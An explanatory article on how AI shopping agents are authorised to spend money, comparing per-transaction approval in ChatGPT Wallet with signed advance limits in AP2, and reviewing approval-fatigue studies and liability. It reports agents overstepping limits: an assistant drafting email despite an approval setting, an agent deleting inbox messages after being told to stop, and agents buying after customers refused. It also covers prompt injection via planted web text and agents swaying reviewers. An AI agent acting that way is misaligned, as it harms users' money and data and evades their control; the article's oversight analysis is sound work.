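# Authorising AI agents to spend money: approval of each transaction, limits set in advance, and who answers for bad outcomes

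## What it means to authorise an agent that spends money

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps to reach it. It can search websites, compare offers and fill in forms, and it can also buy things if someone has connected it to a means of payment. The person or organisation whose money it spends is the principal, and the company that supplies the agent is the provider. Software has made payments for people for decades, through standing orders and subscriptions, but a standing order only repeats one instruction, while an agent chooses the seller, the product and when to buy. Authorising an agent means deciding how many of these choices to hand over, and in what form.

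Suppose a runner asks an agent to buy new shoes. The agent searches a few shops and proposes a basket, showing the model, the size, the shop, the price of $92 with delivery, and the card it would use. The runner notices that the shoe comes in a narrow fit and asks for a wide one. The agent rebuilds the basket and pays only after the runner approves it with a fingerprint. In this arrangement, called per-transaction consent, the principal (here the runner) sees and approves each transaction before the agent makes it.

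In the other version, the runner has already picked a shoe but thinks it too expensive, and tells the agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". That instruction is a stock example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for an open standard that lets agents pay merchants. The agent repeats back what it will buy, and the runner confirms with a biometric check or something similar and can then leave. Some days later the price falls to $97 and the agent buys the shoes. The runner has set standing parameters, which are rules fixed in advance about amounts, payees, categories or dates. The agent may transact within these rules without asking.

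A runner who approves each transaction judges an actual pair of shoes, while one who sets limits in advance judges only a description of future purchases, which leaves things out. AP2 partly addresses this by letting a merchant require the runner to come back and confirm if the merchant is unsure whether it can meet the request, for instance because the runner named no exact product.

### Between approving everything and approving nothing

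Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, sorts delegation into four levels. At the first, the agent fills the basket and a person approves the purchase. At the second, it handles routine purchases, such as renewing a subscription, under a maximum amount or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs on the principal's behalf, with a permission that outsiders can verify. At the fourth, it carries out a whole chain of tasks across several services, comparing, booking, paying and forwarding the invoice. Rida would tighten the limits as the agent's freedom grows, so an agent at the fourth level also needs budgets, lists of permitted sellers and a kill switch.

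Real arrangements mix approval of each transaction with limits set in advance. A principal can ask for a prompt above $50 and none below, or give free rein over groceries and none over travel. But people who can write such rules may not use them to settle anything in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a professional software background the same simulated day with an assistant that attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others decided only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. The rest began by writing four standing rules, one each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private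 information, and marked each rule "allow", "ask" or "never".

The rule-writers were the most lenient, even though they made their choices before any particular temptation came up. They stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for people with the AI reviewer and about 60% for people who had to approve every action. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", including 31 of the 35 rules on money, so those decisions still came back to the rule-writers one at a time. They then said yes more readily, approving the lounge pass in 19 of 31 prompts, compared with 11 of 34 among people who had to approve every action.

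Prompt fatigue is a poor explanation for the rule-writers' leniency, because they saw fewer prompts (about 11 on average, against 18). Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already done the vetting, but Yan's design cannot establish that. The session lasted around 11 minutes, no real money was at stake, and Yan added later recruits to the rule-writing group without random assignment. The finding about the rules themselves seems more reliable than the one about leniency. For spending money, nearly everyone chose an "ask" rule, which amounts to approving each transaction.

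### What makes a parameter "constitutional"

Some designers call the rules that govern their agents constitutional, but the word has no settled meaning. Lawfare, a law and security publication, describes one common use, in which an AI constitution is a public document setting out the principles a laboratory uses to align its model. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), which is about agents that run buildings, distinguishes several senses. One is the legal sense. Another comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who in 1962 distinguished between choosing rules and making choices under them. A third is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles. The paper follows the economists and uses the word for rules that bind every agent,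 whoever built it, and govern how lower rules change. These rules are harder to amend than the lower ones and are enforced by systems separate from the agents.

In the narrower sense useful for payments, standing parameters are constitutional when they bind every transaction and are harder to change than to use. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, meets the second condition. An agent can spend within its policies without asking anyone, but a human must authorise any change that widens its permissions, in some cases with a biometric check. The runner's agent could buy at $97 without asking, but raising the cap to $120 would require the runner's fingerprint. If the agent could raise the cap itself, the cap would do little to limit its spending.

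The first property is harder to get. In *AESP*, an agent with several policies needs only one that permits the purchase, so a loosely worded policy for $300 of urgent purchases can override a $100 cap on shoes. In Yan's prototype, the strictest matching rule applies instead. A principal who writes more than one rule needs to know which convention the software follows, because the same rules give different protection under each. *AgentCity* (2026) applies the same layering to an economy of agents, which may write working rules for their tasks but cannot amend the procedural rules above them. Its claims are still untested hypotheses.

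### Rules that software checks and rules that a model reads

A rule that is hard to change can still be easy to break. An enforced rule is a limit that software outside the model upholds by blocking any transaction that breaks it. An interpreted rule is an instruction or principle that the model applies using its own judgement. If the runner's card has a $100 ceiling, a $101 purchase fails, however good the agent's reasons. If the runner only typed "don't spend more than $100" into a chat, compliance depends on the model still following that instruction late in a long task, when it sees a two-for-one offer, or when a seller has planted text on its page to persuade the agent to ignore the limit.

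Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems for user permissions. Some rely only on the agent's best effort, some have a second AI model review what the first one does, and others use ordinary code that returns the same answer every time. The researchers also tried five commercial agents, which tended either to prompt the user constantly or to leave the review to an AI that the user could barely see or control. Even with a setting named "Needs approval" turned on, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Drafting an email spends no money, and the products may have changed since those trials in May and June 2026. But a payment tool that behaved this way would appear to require consent for each transaction while acting on its own interpretation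 of what the user had allowed. Yan recounts a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Code can enforce only the rules that somebody can write down as a test. The blockchain project Cardano has run into this limit with its own constitution, which governs proposals from people, not AI agents. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a script caps withdrawals from the shared treasury (at 350 million ADA, Cardano's currency, for 2025) and rejects any proposal over the cap before voting starts. Another rule requires a security audit before certain software upgrades, and a committee has to read the evidence. No script can settle whether a proposal fits the community's goals. In the runner's case, code can check price, seller and date as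 it checks the treasury cap, but "comfortable" has to be interpreted. The constitutions that laboratories write for their models also depend on interpretation, because they work through training. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's report that its own constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Code can enforce a category limit such as "shoes only" only after something has decided which goods are shoes. Yan's prototype used a language model to label each of an agent's tools by its consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then used code to apply the user's rule to the label. In a simulation on 120 tools, which Yan chose to include hard cases, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped because the model had labelled those tools wrongly. Ghoroghi makes the general point that a constitution inherits the errors of whatever checks compliance with it.

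### Direction and boundaries

Even a perfectly enforced limit leaves most decisions about a task open. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat divides the principal's job into setting a direction and defining boundaries. Setting a direction means giving the agent a goal and, explicitly or implicitly, a way to rank outcomes. Defining boundaries means choosing which system to use, what to connect it to, and what it may do. The direction affects which option the agent picks, but only the boundaries rule options out, and they don't rank the ones that remain.

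Donnat writes the relation between possible and actual behaviour as sets of actions:

A_actual ⊆ A_pract ∩ A_auth ⊆ A_theor

A_theor holds everything the agent could do given its abilities. A_pract holds what its accounts and connections make feasible, A_auth what the rules permit, and A_actual what it tends to do in practice. The runner's agent might in theory be able to trade shares. With one card and connections to a few shops it can only shop, and the cap permits only purchases under $100. The purchase it makes lies somewhere inside what remains. (The first part of the formula describes an ideal. Donnat adds that agents can act outside their norms, so it holds only as far as something enforces A_auth.)

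A spending limit only shrinks A_auth. A $100 limit still allows the right shoe in the wrong width, old stock that the shop will not take back, or a $99 pair that another shop sells for $70. A lower cap would remove some bad purchases along with some good ones, since price is not what makes a shoe unsuitable. Rules about width and returns would help, but the runner has to think of each one first. If the runner kept adding rules until only one purchase was allowed, they would be approving one particular basket, which is per-transaction consent again.

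Donnat's example is a start-up whose agent trades shares. Management directs it to maximise profit within a chosen set of shares and sets boundaries: limits on the size of each position, a ceiling on total exposure, and a duty to escalate to a human above a threshold. The trading platform also enforces its own limits. These boundaries keep the agent from trading derivatives, even though it could reason about them. It can still lose money through a series of permitted trades in permitted shares.

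### Authority, benefit and loss

Any purchase an agent makes raises three questions: whether the principal authorised it, whether it served the principal, and who bears the loss if it did not. AP2's documentation opens with a similar set, about authority for the particular purchase, the user's true intent, and accountability when something goes wrong. The answers to the first two questions can easily differ. A $103 pair of shoes that fits perfectly exceeds the runner's cap but may still please the runner. A $97 pair in the wrong width is an authorised but unwanted transaction, because the agent followed its orders and met every stated limit but bought shoes that are no use to the runner.

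Repeated purchases widen the gap between what an agent is authorised to buy and what benefits the user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that authorisation rules check each transaction separately and can miss the combined effect of a series. For example, an agent could buy ten pairs of shoes at $97 each without breaking a $100 cap on each transaction. AESP addresses this by keeping running daily, weekly and monthly totals, which catch the combined spending but can't detect whether the user needs ten pairs.

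Five parties can end up with the loss. The principal supplies the money and wants the goods. The provider supplies the agent and writes the terms of use. The merchant sells the goods and has to deliver them. The principal's bank issues the card and approves or declines each payment. The card network carries payment messages between the merchant's side and the bank, and its rules govern disputes between them. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, AP2 allows the provider of a shopping agent to also manage the principal's payment credentials.

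The agent is missing from this list because it has no money of its own and cannot legally owe anything. Rida explains that under European law an agent has no legal personality, bears no liability and cannot be sued, so claims are brought against the people and companies around it. In Donnat's trading example, the firm holds all the liability because the agent lacks the legal capacity to make contracts. Giving an agent control of a wallet changes little, since the funds belong to somebody else. Donnat imagines a future law that would let automated entities make binding commitments through special legal vehicles, and treats it as a source of new risk.

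Somebody else must therefore answer for what the agent does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) traces that responsibility through the mandate, which is the authority that the principal has granted and can revoke. The principal answers for the agent's behaviour while the mandate is in force. Ferreira distinguishes the mandate from ownership, because a vendor may run an agent and be able to switch it off while a customer holds the mandate. In the shoe example, the runner answers for the purchase, although only the provider could have improved the model that made it. This is one form of accountability gap, in which a loss falls on a party that could not have prevented it. In the other form, no party is clearly answerable for the loss.

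A principal can be in a stronger legal position when the agent breaks a limit than when it keeps to it. On Rida's account of European law, a purchase that exceeds clear instructions generally does not bind the principal, unless the seller could reasonably infer authority from the principal's own conduct (apparent authority), and the principal may then have a claim against the provider. The runner with the $97 shoes can't argue this, because the agent followed its instructions. Lawyers who want to give the runner an argument use implied authority, which covers what an agent should reasonably understand its principal to want, and the duty of loyalty, which obliges an agent to act for the principal's benefit.

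## ChatGPT Wallet: the user approves every purchase

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called "dots", pay for things online but requires the user to approve each purchase. OpenAI developed it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is OpenAI's second attempt at shopping, after Instant Checkout, which charged merchants 4% of each sale. Few merchants adopted Instant Checkout, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026, as Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*.

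### From saved card to order confirmation

Suppose the runner from the earlier examples uses the wallet to buy shoes. The runner first adds a card through a secure form, and the bank may want to verify it, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. After this one-time setup, the runner asks the dot for shoes, and the agent finds a pair and prepares the order at the shop's checkout. Before any money moves, the runner sees the merchant, items, total cost and card, and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

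The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that the token works in a shop's existing checkout, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card details. If the token works only once, as Business Today reports, the agent can't reuse it for a second pair. The wallet also keeps a record of what the runner authorised.

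After the user approves a payment, the merchant still has to accept the order. OpenAI warns in its release notes that an approved payment does not always mean a completed order, so the runner should look for the shop's own confirmation. A shop's fraud software may decline or cancel a legitimate purchase because an agent made it, and OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention and payment companies to make this rarer. Some companies do not want agents on their sites at all. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, mentions that Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping assistant and that United Airlines announced restrictions in the week of the launch. Merchants remain responsible for delivery and returns, and buyers keep their existing card dispute rights.

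For now OpenAI offers the wallet only to some ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who must be 18 or older and have an eligible US-issued card and a US billing address. The company charges no transaction fee at launch.

Steele quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will eventually let the agent complete whole purchases without approving each one, once they have set limits on the amount, the kinds of goods or the duration. Hindustan Times reports that the initial rollout does not include such limits, which fits OpenAI's wording better than Business Today's suggestion that users can already set them. The plan predates the wallet. In June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that Visa and OpenAI wanted users to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

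### What the approval record leaves open

If the runner later denies having ordered the shoes, OpenAI can use the record to show that somebody whose face or fingerprint the device recognised approved the purchase. The record is much weaker evidence that the purchase was a good one, or even that the runner read the screen. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a digital signature can establish what the user authorised, but not whether the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

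The runner also approves one basket without seeing the alternatives. The agent may have compared six shops and dropped the cheapest because its page loaded slowly, and the approval screen would not show that. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study, found that people care about these earlier choices. Its participants supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before placing an order, but participants were still frustrated when it had picked one of several valid options without consulting them.

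Contract terms can go missing in the same way. The wallet shows the merchant, items, total and card, but not necessarily the returns policy, the delivery date or a membership that renews next month at full price. A person filling in a checkout form at least has a chance to see a pre-ticked box, though many would miss it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* warns that hidden terms and manipulative defaults are more likely to go unnoticed when an agent fills in the form.

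Neither Hindustan Times nor The Paypers explains whether the item descriptions that the user approves on the wallet's screen come from the shop's checkout or from the agent. If they come from the agent, the runner may be approving a "comfortable wide-fit running shoe" when the shop's listing doesn't mention a wide fit. Copying every field from the shop would fix that error, but the agent would still have chosen what went into the basket, and it could still have argued for the shoes in the chat a minute earlier.

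Anthropic designed the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, to avoid this problem. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's own prose, "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When the engineers tried including the agent's messages and the results of its tools, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A shopper who has been chatting with a dot, by contrast, has read the dot's prose. Outsiders might also exploit a shopper's trust in that prose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to win over human reviewers.

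A better screen does seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to object.

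Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short, conventional description approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered that to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth screen combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do, and people who saw it approved 24.2%. The larger drop, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from adding information. The researchers caution that the further drop with the fourth screen could be chance.

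Their fullest screen used a separate monitor that recorded what the agent had done, so it did not depend on the agent's account. For the runner, an equivalent screen would show the original request ("wide fit, and I want to be able to return them") beside the shop's own listing and terms. It would also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest screen, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the short prompt to 85.8% with the fullest screen.

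### How carefully people check

Even a well-designed approval screen protects users only if they read it. People who see many prompts tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval in submissions to a US government consultation.

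Most of the large-scale evidence comes from programming. Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs commands, and users approve 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

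The controlled study in the same announcement is stronger evidence. An outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

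Anthropic had a reason to present human review unfavourably, because it published these numbers to justify replacing human approval with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. A developer protecting a real project might do better, though the decline over a session suggests their attention would still fade.

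Purchases are easier to review than code for several reasons. A shopper may approve a few purchases a day, while a programmer may face hundreds of prompts. Nearly everyone can judge a price or a shoe size, but a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be obscure even to professionals. Shoppers also have their own money at stake. Anthropic's data offer some support for the idea that people look harder at rarer, more meaningful requests: users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, against 3% of individual permissions. However, users may have rejected plans because they preferred another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

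The fingerprint check probably matters less than it seems. It takes slightly more effort than a click and stops a stranger from approving a purchase, but people unlock their phones the same way all day without thinking about it.

Yan's experiment is closer to ordinary shopping. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 accepted the unrequested travel insurance and 11 accepted the lounge pass. They refused about two-thirds of these purchases, whereas Anthropic's testers refused a much smaller share of dangerous commands. They were less strict about actions that cost nothing, and 30 of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport.

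The money was not real, however, and Yan wrote neutral prompts that did not recommend approval. A commercial agent's prompts may encourage it. Fatigue would matter most after months of using a shopping agent, and nobody in these studies used one for that long.

Complicated purchases may be even harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on people working with an agent that operates a computer. Together, person and agent got one task wrong in one of nine attempts, another in five of ten, and a third in ten of twelve. The errors people missed were often small but had large effects. Hossain and colleagues also report that a redesigned display from the same research helped people find errors faster but made them overconfident.

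### Sixty purchases a month

The effect of attention is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose an agent proposes 60 purchases a month for a household and 3 of them are bad, meaning that the user would refuse them if they understood them. The number of bad purchases that get through is

missed = 60 × 0.05 × (1 − c)

where c is the share of bad purchases that the user catches. A user who catches 80% lets 0.6 through in an average month, or about 7 a year. One who catches 30% lets through 2.1, or about 25 a year. The table puts the catch rates from the experiments into the same formula.

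| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Bad purchases let through per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful user (assumed) | 80% | 0.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 76% | 0.7 |
| Yan, two unrequested purchases | 66% | 1.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 45% | 1.7 |
| Inattentive user (assumed) | 30% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 2.9 |

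The rows cover different tasks and are not forecasts for the wallet. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were bad. People who meet one bad purchase in twenty would probably be less suspicious, so the study's catch rates may overstate how often people would catch bad purchases in real shopping.

The formula also assumes that the user could have spotted every bad purchase. Suppose one of the three is bad for a reason that never appears on the screen, such as a no-returns policy. The careful user still catches 80% of the other two but lets through 1.4 bad purchases a month, more than twice as many as before. Even a user who caught every visible problem would let through one a month unless the screen showed the missing information.

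At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a user who decides on 60 purchases a month would spend about 16 minutes doing so with the short prompt and 33 minutes with the fullest screen. Half a minute of reading may be a poor use of time for a $9 refill of printer paper, but it is clearly worthwhile for a flight.

### Whether to keep asking

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, thinks that approval of every purchase will not and should not last. Wagman calls an agent that needs it "a faster checkout button, not an agent". The objection has some merit, because the runner who wants shoes when the price drops below $100 may be asleep when it does, and the offer may have ended by morning. Other tasks that depend on acting quickly or often have the same problem. Wagman argues that before the approval is dropped, the industry needs better records of what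 users want and clear rules on who pays for mistakes.

A user who approves every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet still hands over most of the work, because searching shops, comparing offers and filling in the checkout usually takes longer than approving the result. The user can still refuse a purchase. How useful that is depends on how often the agent gets things wrong, and the product is so new that nobody outside OpenAI knows.

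The limited evidence on agents' mistakes at the moment of purchase favours keeping user approval. *ShopSimulator* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants with simulated customers and classified the errors in failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Nearly 80% of the errors at the buying step were purchases that the agent made without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly refused. This figure covers only errors in failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often such purchases happen overall, and newer models may do better. Still, it supports having software outside the agent hold the payment until the user approves, as the wallet does.

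Human supervision also helps with manipulative websites. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants were less likely to fall for a dark pattern when they supervised an agent. Supervising also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The participants saw more than a wallet user who sees only the final basket, because they watched the agent work.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that users were comfortable with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate. It treats the right frequency as a balance between the time that checking takes and the effort of finding and redoing mistakes. But it is hard to learn how accurate an agent is. If 5% of its purchases were bad, a month of 60 purchases would still include no bad ones about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a clean month, even with perfect checking, only just counts as evidence against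 an error rate that high.

A month with no rejected purchases tells an inattentive user much less about the agent. A user who notices only 30% of bad purchases would find nothing wrong in about 40% of months, even if the agent made three mistakes a month on average (0.985⁶⁰ ≈ 0.40). The agent would seem better to that user than it is, and the approval history for those months would look the same as that of an agent that made no mistakes.

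The payments industry expects agents to stop asking for approval once users have approved enough purchases. In June 2026 Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told reporters that at first people would get a notification to approve each of most agent purchases. He then asked them to imagine doing this a thousand times: "And then your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'" The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* called the shopper's answer to that question "the whole bet".

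Programmers have mostly answered as Forestell expects. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In October 2026 it announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, extending it well beyond coding. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

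Forestell is probably right about what people will do, but a thousand approvals would be a poor reason for an agent to make the offer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and that clicking "allow" many times is not by itself evidence that someone wants the system to decide for them. At 60 proposed purchases a month, the household would reach a thousand in about 17 months. If 50 of those (5%) were bad and the user caught 30% of the bad ones, the user would refuse 15 purchases and approve 985, including 35 bad ones.

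Those 35 approvals would also count against the user in any dispute over the money, because each one records consent. The provider would have a biometric confirmation for a purchase that the user barely looked at, with items chosen by the provider's own agent. Returns, refund requests and a careful review of a random sample of past orders would give a better estimate of the error rate than the approvals do. A user could reasonably want to see that estimate before agreeing to stop checking.

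## The Agent Payments Protocol: the user signs limits in advance

ChatGPT Wallet makes the runner approve every basket. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, also lets the runner sign limits in advance and leave the agent to buy. The companies that handle the sale check the agent's purchase against those limits before any money moves. AP2 is a set of message formats and rules that agents, merchants and payment companies can build into their software. More than 60 organisations collaborated on it, according to Massar in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*.

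Mehrotra (2025) described purchases made in the user's absence when presenting PayPal's support for the protocol on launch day. But the first version of AP2, 0.1, focused on users who were present and left absent users for a later release. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that this release, version 0.2, came out on 28 April 2026.

Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the aim is to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group will write specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

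### Open and closed mandates

A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The signature shows whose key signed the record, and any later change makes the signature invalid. AP2 uses two kinds of mandate because different companies need different information. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, including the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that holds the user's payment details.

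Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate states conditions for a purchase that has not happened yet, such as one pair of a particular shoe for at most $119.99. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, such as that pair from a particular shop for $119. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates themselves. Users who want to leave sign open mandates instead, and the agent later signs the closed ones on their behalf.

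For absent users, version 0.1 had an "intent mandate" containing the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The merchant would use this description to decide whether it could fill the order. Version 0.2 replaces the description with constraints that software can test, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to test them. Because code now enforces the runner's limits, they are much harder to evade through persuasion, but a wish such as "comfortable" no longer has an obvious place in the signed record.

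### From the runner's signature to the receipts

Suppose the runner wants shoes for under $120 by Friday and does not want to wait for the right offer. The purchase would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software that no language model controls.
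2. The runner reads the limits and confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each one names the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it. The runner leaves.
3. The agent finds a pair and asks the shop for a checkout. The shop signs a record of the order, which commits it to the items and the price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order and signs both with its own key.
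5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks one against the other and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token to the shop with the open and closed checkout mandates. The shop checks the order against the runner's constraints and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then each return a signed receipt.

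When the runner is present, the shop signs the order first. The runner then sees the finished checkout on the trusted surface and signs the closed mandates directly, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. If the runner is absent, a company that cannot evaluate one of the constraints must refuse the purchase, and it can return an error that sends the order to the runner for approval.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page takes control of a model, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. If a shop's page persuades the runner's agent to buy a $400 watch, the credential provider should refuse to issue a token. This protection works only if the companies run the checks, whereas some blockchain wallets enforce the limits in the code that controls the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers the use of AP2 within a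 wider shopping standard, requires a merchant to refuse any order without a checkout mandate once both sides support the extension.

A "user-signed" mandate in AP2 may be signed by the agent's provider. AP2 allows two ways of signing. In one, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the provider shows the user the limits and then signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but the proof of the user's consent is then the provider's statement that it asked, and the provider may be the user's opponent in a dispute if the purchase goes wrong.

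The provider must also stop its agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent must not present the mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. AP2 tells providers to protect those receipts from the model. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to.

### What the runner can forbid

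Version 0.2 defines ten constraints. The first two in the table belong to the open checkout mandate and the rest to the open payment mandate.

| Constraint | What it limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Shops where the agent may buy | Merchant |
| Line items | Acceptable products, by ID, and the quantity of each | Merchant |
| Amount range | Currency, maximum and optional minimum for one payment | Credential provider, and network where involved |
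| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | Credential provider, and network where involved |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use | Credential provider, and network where involved |
| Allowed payment initiators | Which companies may start a payment for the user | Credential provider, and network where involved |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest date of payment | Credential provider, and network where involved |
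| Recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may reuse the mandate | Credential provider, and network where involved |
| Budget | Total spending across repeated payments | Credential provider, and network where involved |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Payment processor, in AP2's example flow |

The recurrence and budget limits address the earlier problem of ten pairs at $97 each, and whoever checks them has to keep a running total, as in AESP. The line-items rule requires the order to contain everything on the runner's list and nothing else, so a runner who authorises shoes and socks in one mandate can't get the shoes from one shop and the socks from another.

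The split between the two mandates protects the runner's privacy. The shop sees the acceptable products but not the $119.99 ceiling, as long as a separate company processes its payments and the agent does not reveal the ceiling. The credential provider sees the ceiling but not the shoes. As a result, no company checking a normal purchase compares the whole order with everything the runner asked for. In a dispute, an adjudicator can put the two halves together because both closed mandates contain the same code, computed from the shop's signed order.

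The rules also work only if every company interprets them the same way. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which software following the definition would read as about one dollar. Developers would probably catch a limit so low that it blocks nearly every purchase, but they would more easily miss one that is a hundred times too high.

### A $119 pair in the wrong width

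The runner needs a wide fit but tells the agent only "running shoes, under $120, by Friday". The agent chooses one model in the runner's size. It lists two product IDs as acceptable, one for the standard width and one for the wide, both under the same title. The runner sees a familiar shoe, two reputable shops and a sensible price, and signs. On Thursday one of the shops cuts the standard-width pair to $119 as a final sale, and the agent buys it.

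| Field | What the runner signed | What the agent presented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Two named shops | One of the two | Pass |
| Line items | One pair, from two product IDs | One pair, standard-width ID | Pass |
| Amount range | At most 11,999 cents, US dollars | 11,900 cents, US dollars | Pass |
| Allowed payees | The same two shops | The shop that sold the shoes | Pass |
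| Payment instruments | The runner's card | The runner's card | Pass |
| Execution date | No later than Friday, 23:59 | Thursday | Pass |
| Reference | Code for the open checkout mandate | Matching code | Pass |
| Width | No constraint | Standard | Nobody checks |
| Returns | No constraint | Final sale | Nobody checks |

The signatures are valid too, so the shop, the credential provider and the payment processor all did their jobs. The transaction was authorised but unwanted, and the runner has paid $119 for shoes that do not fit and that the shop will not take back.

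If the list of acceptable items had held only the wide version's ID, the shop would have had to reject the order. AP2 can therefore express "wide fit" with an existing constraint, provided that somebody thinks of it before the runner signs and the shop gives each width its own ID.

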